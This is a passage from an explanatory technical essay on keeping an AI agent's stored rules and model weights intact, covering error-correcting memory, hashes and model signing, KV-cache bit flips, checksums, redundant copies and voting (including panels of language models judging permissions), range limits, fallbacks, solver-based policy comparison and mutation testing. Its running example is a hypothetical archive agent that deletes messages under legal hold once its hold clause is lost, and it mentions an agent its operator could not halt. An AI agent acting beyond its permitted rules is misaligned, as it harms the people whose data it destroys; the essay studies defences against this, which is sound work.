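An eighth bit, a parity bit for the whole word, solves that problem. One flip makes the number of 1s odd, and the circuit corrects the flipped bit. Two flips leave the number even while other checks fail, so the circuit reports an error that it can't repair. But three flips can look like one. If positions 3, 5 and 6 all flip, only the overall parity check fails, so the circuit treats the eighth bit as faulty and returns 0101 as good data.

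Server memory commonly applies the same idea to 64 data bits with 8 check bits. Seven of the check bits can identify any of 127 positions, enough to cover the 71 bits they protect (six could identify only 63), and the eighth records the overall parity. The scheme uses 12.5 per cent more memory and checks each word every time it is read. It corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, but may miscorrect three or more, or miss them altogether.

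Some AI systems lack this protection. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, note that graphics processors with GDDR memory commonly ship with error correction switched off, and that cloud customers can disable it. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, cite a field study of server memory in which the usual error-correction scheme could not handle a substantial share of the faults.

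Memory with all eight check bits would detect the two-bit faults that Rubey and colleagues put into their agents' models, and the system would normally stop the program. The silent faults in those experiments are therefore closest to faults in memory with error correction turned off, or to faults that flip three or more bits in one word.

*SANAI* (2026) embeds stronger error-correcting codes in the model's weights. One of these codes can correct four bit flips in each group of 24 weights. It also spreads neighbouring weights across different groups, so that a cluster of flips doesn't exceed what any one group can correct. In tests with 500 deliberately harmful flips, spreading the weights restored nearly normal accuracy in five of six cases.

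### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short value, in this case 256 bits. Random damage has a chance of about 1 in 10⁷⁷ of leaving the hash unchanged. A 32-bit CRC is usually good enough to detect accidental damage, but it is easy to make a second file with the same CRC. Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256, so the hash can identify any copy of an approved file.

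*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a typical use of checksums in training a model on computers around the world. Each worker downloads the latest weights in pieces, assembles them and compares their SHA-256 hash with the one from the training computers. If the hashes differ, the worker discards the weights and tries the next version, because a second download would probably arrive too late to be useful.

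In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their software splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once on a graphics processor, then combines the results in pairs until one hash remains. Their fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the ordinary processor and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model. The software can also produce a hash for each layer, which is slower but narrows down where the damage is.

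A hash mismatch can't show whether a change matters, because a flip in the lowest fraction bit of one weight and a change that removes every refusal both produce one. The comparison also depends on a trustworthy reference hash, which a digital signature can authenticate. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

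In June 2025 the industry group OpenSSF published a standard format for signing AI models. A signer lists the hash of every file in the model, including its configuration and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and puts one signature on the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). Verification therefore fails even if someone replaces only a configuration file. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle have adopted the format. NVIDIA signs its models just before it publishes them, so a valid signature doesn't rule out damage from training or any other earlier step.

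It also doesn't cover what happens to the file afterwards. Many people run a model in a quantized form, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and someone other than the original publisher often does the conversion. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked at 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such files. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. This result was almost inevitable, because the common file format has no field for the necessary details of the software build.

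The conversions can be repeatable. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. Much of the variation comes from small differences in how compilers round numbers, and a single compiler setting removed these differences on the machines they tested. Without such a setting, two untampered conversions can have different hashes, so a mismatch doesn't show that anything is wrong.

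### Between loading and use

A model can stay in memory for weeks after a program has checked its file. If a bit in memory flips on the second day, a hash check from the first day won't reveal it. Error-correcting memory can catch some of these later errors because it checks data each time it is read, but it doesn't check data that isn't read. An emergency setting could collect one flip in March and another in June, and by then the memory can no longer correct the error.

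Memory scrubbing prevents this build-up. The hardware periodically reads every word, corrects any single flip and writes the result back. At the extreme rate estimated for aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm, 60 flips per hour in each gigabyte, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, or 1.75 billion memory words, would have 840 flips an hour. After a day without scrubbing, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that two had hit the same word. Scrubbing once an hour would cut that day's risk to about 0.5 per cent, and halving the interval would roughly halve it again.

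Software can also re-check a model without hashing every weight. Tahmasivand and colleagues' method, LM-Fix, runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the numbers from its last layer with a stored copy. They injected 500,000 single-bit flips into each of ten models and ran the check after every user request. With a 200-token test input, LM-Fix caught between 91.1 and 99.8 per cent of the flips, depending on the model, and added between 1.0 and 7.7 per cent to the running time. Their headline figure of more than 94 per cent matches the average, but five of the models were below it. With 1,000 tokens, it caught at least 96.8 per cent of the flips in every model, but added up to 28.9 per cent to the running time.

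Most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these flips safe because they barely changed perplexity. That is probably right for most of them, but perplexity averages a model's predictions over ordinary text, so it would hardly change if the model handled one rare exception differently.

Another approach checks the weights each time they move from memory to the processor. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides the check values in the lowest bits of the quantized weights, so they don't have to be fetched separately. The processor can start calculating before the check is complete, but the results can't leave the chip until the check passes. Nobody has yet built the chip, but in simulations with a small model the method added 0.41 per cent to the running time, compared with 1.95 per cent for a design with separate check values. It also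 made the model slightly less accurate, raising perplexity by less than 0.4 per cent on average.

Integrity checks on standing instructions have a similar gap. A server can save time by processing a shared system prompt once and keeping the intermediate numbers, known as the KV cache, for later requests. This cache is another copy of the rules. If one of its numbers changes, the prompt text stays correct, but every later request that uses the cache is processed with damaged data.

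Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in such a cache in 2,400 trials. The answers became nonsense in 176 trials, and in another 1,899 some or all of the answers changed without becoming nonsense. One changed answer listed oxygen instead of helium as an example of an atom. Differences like this may be harmless, and the researchers didn't test prompts that contained safety rules. But across a further 24,000 requests, the damage affected later requests about as often as earlier ones.

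Their remedy is to hash each block of the cache when the server creates it and again before each reuse. In a test, this caught all 120 bit flips and gave no false alarms in 3,000 undamaged requests. It would miss a flip that occurs in the short gap between the check and the moment the graphics processor reads the block. The overhead was negligible, but it was measured only for one request at a time on a computer whose processors share memory. On most servers, checking a block would also require copying about 2.25 MiB out of the graphics processor. The maintainers of vLLM, the serving software in the test, declined the patch because they considered the attack it was meant to stop implausible, which leaves open how often accidental flips occur.

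### Checking the calculation

All these checks compare stored data, so they miss errors made during calculation. If a processor multiplies two correct numbers and gets a wrong answer, the memory stores that answer with matching check bits. To detect such errors during training, ByteDance uses checksums on matrix multiplication, which calculate the same total in two ways. For large matrices they add well under 1 per cent to the arithmetic. The extra reading from memory often adds more overhead, so Huang and colleagues propose checksums only for selected layers.

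Because rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, the engineer has to choose how large a difference counts as a fault. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured about 80 million differences in fault-free bfloat16 calculations and set a threshold that should give one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. He then flipped one bit in each of 1,000 results:

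| Part of the number that changed | Faults caught |
|---|---:|
| Upper four exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
| Lower four exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
| Sign bit | 156 of 200 |
| Upper four fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

Khosla's check caught 76 per cent of exponent flips, short of the 90 per cent target he had set before collecting any data. Flipping two or four of the lowest fraction bits didn't make detection easier, because their combined effect was still smaller than the normal rounding error. He tested only one model of graphics processor and changed only the finished results, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real faults would escape detection. ByteDance's version should do better on small errors, because it computes its totals before the results are rounded to 16 bits.

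Khosla points out that when Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their 15 defective machines, using more precise 32-bit numbers, the checksums missed the corruption on 14. According to Ma and colleagues, most of the errors were small enough to pass as rounding.

Some designs deliberately leave small errors uncorrected. *ReaLM* (2025) first measures how much error a model can tolerate, then saves computation by not repeating calculations whose errors seem harmless. But whether an error seems harmless depends on the test, and a test of general ability could miss a weakened rule.

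A checksum on the calculation can also fail to detect damage to the weights. In the earlier example, the weight matrix had rows (1, 4) and (5, 2), with row sums of 5 and 7. If the stored 4 becomes 0 before the check begins, multiplying the row (2, 3) by the matrix gives (17, 6), which sums to 23. The new row sums, 1 and 7, also give 23 (2 × 1 + 3 × 7), so the check passes. If the software had saved the row sums when somebody approved the model, the expected total would still be 31 and the check would fail.

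### Rules written as text

A hash works as well for a page of instructions as for a model. Teams that keep their prompts in Git, the usual system for tracking versions of software, get a hash of each version automatically. Instruction files can also be signed. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes how the company signs "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. One signature covers the whole folder by default, so checking it can reveal a missing line in a supporting document as well as in the main instructions.

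The running system has to check the text it has loaded against the hash of the currently approved version. The obsolete instructions that returned to Grok's prompt in July 2025 had once been a proper version, so they could have had a valid hash. Comparing them with the current version's hash would have exposed the error, unless the faulty update had also replaced that hash. Prompts that include the date or the user's name change every time, so the harness can hash the fixed part before it fills in the rest.

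Suppose the owner of the mail archive approves the full rule. If the hold clause later disappears from the file, the hash changes and the agent can refuse to start. But if somebody leaves out the clause while typing the rule, and the owner approves it without noticing, the hash is computed from the shorter version. Every later check will pass, and a signature will prove only that the owner approved that version.

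Hashes can't verify a summary produced by compaction, because the summary is new text with no approved hash to match. One summary might say "skip anything on legal hold" and another might not mention holds at all. Neither matches the hash of the original rule, so comparing hashes can't distinguish the faithful summary from the one that lost the clause. A harness can hash a rule that it pins and reinserts word for word, but a person or another system has to check the meaning of the rest of the summary.

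## Redundant copies, voting and safe fallback

An integrity check can show that a stored rule has changed, but the controller then needs either a correct copy of the rule or a safe way to operate without it. Duplication can also reveal calculation errors, which checks on stored data miss.

### Two copies

The simplest design stores a value twice and compares the copies before each use. If one copy of the motor's shutdown limit reads 100 degrees and the other reads 228, the controller can detect the error but can't determine which copy is correct. Giving each copy its own checksum solves this, because only the damaged copy will fail its check.

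Some programs store the second copy inverted, with every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0. The limit of 100 is 01100100 in binary, and its inverse is 10011011. Inverting one copy helps the program detect a fault that affects both copies in the same way. If a fault fills the memory with zeros, two plain copies still match and give a limit of 0, which on a DeltaQuad drone would switch off the geofence. An inverted copy would also become 00000000, but the inverse of 0 is 11111111, so the program would find a mismatch.

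Lockstep applies the same idea to calculation. Two processors run the same instructions on the same inputs, and a circuit compares their outputs at every step. Designers often run one processor slightly behind the other, so a brief dip in voltage hits them at different points in the program. Lockstep catches a fault in either processor, but not a damaged rule that both read. It also requires calculations that produce exactly the same result each time, as Ma and colleagues arranged for their paired machines.

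Engineers can also compare the outputs of two different programs. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The Airbus A310 uses a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps, the surfaces that change the wing's shape for take-off and landing. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turn red if two programs disagree. Both systems have a safe response to disagreement, so they don't have to work out which program is right.

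### Three copies and a majority vote

With three copies, a controller can keep working through a fault by using the value that at least two of them share. Let *r* be the probability that one copy is correct, and suppose that the copies fail independently. All three are correct with probability *r*³. Exactly two are correct with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*), because any one of the three could be the wrong one. The probability that the vote is right is therefore

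> R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

If *r* is 0.99, *R* is 0.9997, so failures fall from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. If *r* is 0.4, *R* is 0.352, and the vote is worse than a single copy. Subtracting *r* shows where the change occurs:

> R − r = r(1 − r)(2r − 1)

This is positive only when *r* is more than one half, and the same condition applies to larger votes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that a committee of independent voters approaches perfect accuracy as it grows if each voter is right more than half the time.

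A good copy becomes less reliable over time if nobody repairs it. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage every month. After 69 months, each is about as likely to be damaged as intact, so the vote no longer helps. After 91 months, *r*, the chance that a copy is right, is 0.4. If the controller instead uses the vote each month to correct any damaged copy, the chance that it still has the right value after 91 months is about 97 per cent.

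The formula counts any two damaged copies as a failure, even if the damage differs. But if all three copies hold different values, there is no majority, so the controller can at least detect the fault. Voting on each bit separately may also recover the original value. For example, if the original is 100 and the copies read 228, 116 and 101, each copy has one flipped bit in a different place, and the bit-by-bit vote gives 100.

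The circuit or program that counts the votes can fail too. If it works only 99 per cent of the time, three copies with an *r* of 0.99 give a system that is right 98.97 per cent of the time, slightly worse than one copy.

A controller can also replace a damaged rule from a reference copy, provided that the copy is current. An outdated copy could bring back obsolete instructions, as the update to Grok's prompt did. Restoring the rule doesn't undo the effects of the damage. An archive agent that ran for a week without its hold clause may have a list of messages it has cleared for deletion. If it gets the clause back but keeps the list, it could still delete messages under hold.

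### When the copies fail together

Suppose somebody drops the hold clause from the archive rule before the software makes three copies. All three versions permit the agent to delete the 5 approved messages under hold, so the vote is unanimous and wrong. The motor's limit has the same weakness:

| Fault | Two plain copies | Value and inverse | Three plain copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy changes to 228 | Detected | Detected | Corrected |
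| All copies become zeros | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Operator enters 228 before copying | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Even rare shared faults can cause most of a vote's failures. Suppose each of three copies is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of those errors come from faults that damage all three copies in the same way. The vote then fails about once in 800 times, compared with once in 3,400 if the copies failed independently. Adding more copies can't bring the rate below once in 1,000, because the shared faults affect every copy. Hardware can fail this way too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

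### Programs written by different people

N-version programming aims to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test whether they do.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs applied 15 conditions to radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program passed 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from a heavily tested reference program's results.

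Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed at once on two tests. If their failures had been independent, with the same individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, a fault that resembles a missing clause. It made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a poor understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear.

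Algirdas Avižienis, lead author of the taxonomy of faults and failures described earlier, had helped develop N-version programming. He and three of his former students objected that the experiment was small, that its development process was casual, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had lower failure rates than any their critics had published, and that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 more programs that confirmed their result. That study is not wholly independent evidence, because Knight co-wrote it, but John Kelly, one of the critics, was also a co-author.

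Mark Joseph, another critic, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted every case in which most of the programs failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has also failed. Which side is right depends on the controller. A vote with no majority is harmless for the Gothenburg signals because the trains stop, but for an aircraft's flight controls it could be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

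In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that a three-way vote among Knight and Leveson's programs still failed 19 times less often, on average, than one program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict how much a particular system would gain.

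Tests cannot supply the answer for the most critical systems either. The usual target for an airliner is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three described earlier, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli therefore argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

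Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

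Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed, but the others averaged 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. This suggests that voting removed the outlier and most isolated errors but had almost no effect on one shared fault.

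### Language models as voters

Language models often make the same mistakes, which can limit the value of asking several whether an action is allowed and following the majority. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random guessing would give 33 per cent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

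Correlation of this kind reduces the number of useful votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If *k* models vote and the average correlation between their errors is φ, the effective number of independent votes is

> n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a φ of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6, however many were added. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas nine independent voters would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9 per cent of items. Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items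 on which those people disagreed.

Results are similar for questions with documented answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, above the average model but below the best one, which scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which. A few questions were flawed or ambiguous, which would exaggerate the agreement slightly.

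Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a panel of models from different developers chose among candidate solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. The panel chose correctly on 57 per cent of them, compared with 37 per cent for the most common answer from a single model. Wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ, so they rarely form a majority. But on a broad multiple-choice test, every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer to 14 per cent of the questions.

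A permission decision usually has only two options, allow or refuse, so all the wrong votes go to the same option. Panels that judge whether an answer is correct have the same limitation, and in *SLMJury* (2026) the best panel of three models beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

None of these studies tested whether different models break the same rules. How much a vote protects a stored rule probably depends on the kind of damage. A random bit flip in one model's weights doesn't affect the others, so even with three copies of one model on separate machines, the two intact copies could outvote the damaged one. Voting helps much less if an error in training or a common misconception affects several models. If compaction removes the hold clause from a summary that all the models read, voting can't restore the clause. At least one model would have to read the approved rule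 from a separate store.

That model would still lose a majority vote, two to one. The controller can let any one voter block an action that is hard to undo. If three independent checkers are each right 99 per cent of the time, all three would wrongly approve only one in a million forbidden deletions, but they would block about 3 per cent of permitted ones. Wrongful approvals would be more common if the checkers' errors were correlated, as the mistakes of Kohli's unanimous panels suggest.

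### Range limits

A range check works without a second copy. The controller rejects any value outside a set range, or replaces it with the nearest value inside the range. If the motor's software accepts only shutdown limits between 90 and 115 degrees, it rejects four of the eight possible bit flips, including the one that would let the motor burn out. The four it accepts change the limit by 8 degrees or less.

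The same method can limit enormous values inside a neural network. Engineers record the range of values that each layer produces on ordinary inputs, and the software replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit. If a layer normally produces values between −20 and 20, an output of 10³⁷ becomes 20. The new value is still wrong, but it is no longer large enough to outweigh every other value. Replacing values can also hide a fault, so the software should record each replacement.

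A lost clause seldom produces an extreme number. For example, when the single neuron described earlier loses its hold clause, it scores an old, approved message that is under hold at 0.5, which is a normal value.

Limits on actions can still reduce the harm. With a cap of 60 deletions, an agent that had lost the approval clause would stop at 60 instead of reaching 360, but one that had lost the hold clause would still make its 50 deletions. The cap is also a stored value that can be corrupted, as the array limits on Mars Global Surveyor were, so it is safer in a separate store.

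### What to do when copies disagree

A controller that detects a fault it cannot correct has four main options. It can stop, hold its present state, hand over to a person or another controller, or follow simpler rules.

Stopping is safe for an archive agent, because old mail can be archived later, but not for an aircraft in flight. The A310's flap system can disconnect only because the crew has backup procedures for flying and landing without it. If a computer controlling the elevators fails, control has to pass to a working one, and the switchover itself carries risk. The pitch-down on JetBlue flight 1230 probably happened during such a switchover.

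Holding the last command gives the system more time, but an elevator position that is safe for a second may become dangerous if held for a minute. Handing control to a person also takes time, and the person must be able to intervene, which Summer Yue could not do from her phone.

Simpler fallback rules keep part of the service running. An archive agent that can't confirm its deletion rule could continue to label messages without deleting any. The fallback rules need their own storage and regular tests, because a fault in them can stay hidden until an emergency, as one did in Mars Global Surveyor's antenna setting.

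Designers also have to choose how large a disagreement must be, and how long it must last, to trigger the fallback. The A310's two processors aren't synchronized, so small, brief differences between their outputs are normal. A strict threshold would disconnect the flaps needlessly, while a loose one would give a faulty command more time to act. Returning to normal operation needs a stricter test than leaving it, because copies that agree again may agree on the wrong value.

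## Checking the content of rules

The hash of the archive rule changes if somebody deletes the legal-hold clause, but also if somebody reorders the three conditions. To tell a dangerous edit from a harmless one, an engineer has to compare which actions the two versions permit.

### Comparing two versions with a solver

An explicit rule is a logical formula that is true for the requests it permits and false for all others. An engineer can therefore compare two versions of a rule with a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for a request that the new version permits and the old one denies.

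Let A mean that a message is over a year old, P that the owner has approved its deletion, and H that it is under legal hold. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The full rule is A ∧ P ∧ ¬H, and without its hold clause it is A ∧ P. A request that only the damaged rule permits must satisfy

> (A ∧ P) ∧ ¬(A ∧ P ∧ ¬H)

The second part is true if at least one of the original conditions fails, which is the same as ¬A ∨ ¬P ∨ H. Since the first part requires both A and P, only one possibility remains:

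> A ∧ P ∧ H

The solver returns a counterexample, such as a message that is 400 days old, approved and under hold. It shows that the two rules differ and what harm the damage could do. The solver would find it even if no message in the archive were under hold at the time.

The engineer also searches for a request that the old rule permits and the new one denies. That formula, (A ∧ P ∧ ¬H) ∧ ¬(A ∧ P), contradicts itself, so the solver reports that no such request exists. This proves the result for every possible request, which random tests can't do.

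| Change to the archive rule | Example of a newly permitted deletion | Example of a newly refused deletion | New rule compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold clause missing | 400 days old, approved, under hold | None | More permissive |
| Approval clause missing | 400 days old, not approved, no hold | None | More permissive |
| "Not" missing from the hold clause | 400 days old, approved, under hold | 400 days old, approved, no hold | Incomparable |
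| Age limit 109 days instead of 365 | 200 days old, approved, no hold | None | More permissive |
| Age limit 877 days instead of 365 | None | 400 days old, approved, no hold | Less permissive |
| Conditions in a different order | None | None | Equivalent |

### Zelkova

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs such comparisons on a large scale. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that compares the policies controlling access to cloud resources. Zelkova uses SMT solvers, which can handle numbers and text as well as true and false values.

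An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny access. A request succeeds if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. In one of the paper's examples, a university wants a policy that lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. A second policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second policy permits everything the first does. But the second policy also lets students read any other file in the folder, such as the class roster, and lets strangers read the answers.

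Another example is a message queue that should accept messages from only one source. A condition that the source must equal the approved one works as intended. If the writer adds the prefix "ForAllValues", the condition checks the source only if the request has one. A request without a source then passes, so anyone can send messages to the queue. This mistake is hard to find by reading because the condition is still there and looks stricter than before.

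An engineer can use Zelkova without an earlier version of the policy, by writing a boundary policy that permits everything acceptable and checking that the real policy permits nothing more. For the archive, the boundary could permit any action except deleting a message under legal hold. The owner could then change the age limit from one year to two without changing the boundary, and the check would still fail if the hold clause disappeared.

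The comparison can be very slow in theory, because wildcards in the policies make it PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In practice, Zelkova handled 99 per cent of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. One of them, AWS Config, runs its checks whenever a customer changes a policy. If the solvers run out of time or the policy has a feature that Zelkova doesn't support, the result is "unknown", which a cautious operator should treat as a failed check. In 2018, Zelkova didn't yet show users a concrete request that explained the result.

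A short program can check a small rule by trying every case, since three yes/no conditions have only eight combinations. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk by people who had built a simplified version of Zelkova, argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. That is reasonable for small policies, but Backes and colleagues report that people who tried to list every possible request to an AWS policy soon found it impractical.

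### Cedar

Cedar, the language of the refund policy described earlier, came later, and its designers planned for this kind of analysis from the start. According to *Cedar* (2024), the translation from policies to logic is sound and complete, which roughly means that the solver misses no real difference between two policies and reports no false ones. The designers also proved important properties of the language using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) adds that the translated questions are decidable, so a solver can always reach an answer in principle, though it may take longer than an operator is willing to wait.

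A proof about a policy depends on how the system treats errors. If a policy causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that policy and decides using the others. Suppose a message's record has lost its legal-hold field. If the hold clause is part of the permission to delete, Cedar ignores the permission and the message is safe. But if the hold is a separate prohibition, Cedar ignores the prohibition and the agent can delete the message. Cedar has a validator that helps writers avoid such mistakes. A separate prohibition also overrides every permission, so it still protects held messages if a permission loses its hold clause.

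### Deleting clauses on purpose

Many teams rely on tests of particular requests, which AWS says catch only obvious problems when policies change. A team can measure how good its tests are through mutation testing, by deleting each clause of a policy in turn and running the tests on each damaged copy. If a damaged copy passes every test, the tests would also miss that damage in real use.

Four tests are enough for the archive rule. One message meets all three conditions, and each of the others violates a different one:

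| Version of the rule | Meets all conditions | Only too new | Only lacks approval | Only under hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Delete | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Age clause missing | Delete | **Delete** | Keep | Keep |
| Approval clause missing | Delete | Keep | **Delete** | Keep |
| Hold clause missing | Delete | Keep | Keep | **Delete** |
| "Not" missing from the hold clause | **Keep** | Keep | Keep | **Delete** |
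| Whole rule missing | **Keep** | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Bold entries are wrong decisions, and every damaged version has at least one. All four tests are needed. For example, only the last message can reveal the loss of the hold clause alone, and only the first can reveal the loss of the whole rule. The archive's 35 old messages that are under hold and lack approval cannot reveal the loss of a single clause, because the other clause still protects them.

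The tests are more sensitive when the messages' ages are close to the limit. If the messages that pass the age condition are 366 days old and the one that fails it is 365 days old, the tests also detect the bit flips that change the limit to 109 or 877 days.

Aviation has a similar requirement for software whose failure could prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. The certification standard DO-178B requires tests of this software to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that each condition must take both values, each decision must have both outcomes, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The four archive tests meet this requirement because each of the last three messages differs from the first in one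 condition and gets the opposite decision.

A decision with *n* inputs generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. For 36 inputs, that is at least 37 tests, compared with about 69 billion for every combination, which would take 22 years to run at 100 tests per second. Software from five airborne systems contained two expressions this large, with between 36 and 76 conditions.

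Weaker standards can miss a lost clause. Suppose a tester uses one message that meets all three conditions and another that fails all three because it is too new, unapproved and under hold. Across the two tests, every condition has been both true and false, and the agent has made both decisions. But the agent would still keep the second message after losing any one or two of the conditions, because the message would fail whichever remained.

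The tests also have to come from the requirements. Hayhurst and colleagues warn in their tutorial that tests based on the code can't reveal a requirement the code leaves out. If an archive rule has lost its hold clause, tests generated from that rule would cover only the two remaining conditions.

### Evidence from satellite software and access policies

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) examined whether MC/DC finds errors that ordinary functional tests miss. They tested the software that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite, and then added tests until they achieved MC/DC.

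One error involved the satellite's four solar panels. An early version of the software stored a 1 when the panels were deployed. Its developers later gave each panel its own bit, so that four deployed panels gave the value 15, but parts of the code still checked for a 1. After deployment, the software would have used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite. The effect was too small to notice in the functional tests. The testers found the error because they couldn't make the check for a 1 take both values, true and false.

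Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 per cent of all testing time. The evidence comes from one program, and it supports adding tests more clearly than it supports choosing MC/DC over weaker standards. A weaker standard would also have caught the solar-panel error, though Dupuy and Leveson attribute this to the particular form of the condition. Testers found another problem only because of MC/DC, but it would have done no damage.

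Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, applied mutation testing to 11 access policies. They introduced 11 kinds of fault, such as deleting a rule's condition or changing "permit" to "deny", which produced 906 damaged policies. They then compared three sets of test requests:

| Test requests | Average number per policy | Average share of faults found |
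|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 50 | 47% |
| Selected from the random requests to cover the same parts of the policy | 3.6 | 38% |
| Generated by comparing versions of the policy | 5.6 | 59% |

To generate the third set, a program reversed the effect of one rule at a time and found a request for which the original and altered policies gave different results. About six of these requests exposed more faults than 50 random ones. The difference was greatest for a conference-management policy with 15 rules. The random requests triggered none of its rules and exposed none of its 82 faults, while 15 generated requests exposed 79.

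Even the best test set missed about two faults in five. Some of these faults may have been harmless changes that no test could detect, especially changes to how a policy combines several rules. The generated requests were also designed to test whole rules, not to make each condition both true and false. Only five of the policies had any conditions, so at most 34 of the 906 damaged policies had lost one. The percentages are therefore better evidence about access-policy faults in general than about lost conditions.

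To find missing tests, an engineer can delete a clause and have a solver search for a request on which the original and damaged rules give different results. Any such request becomes a new test. If none exists, the clause was redundant, and no test could detect its loss. For the missing hold clause, the solver's counterexample from the first comparison is the fourth test in the archive table.

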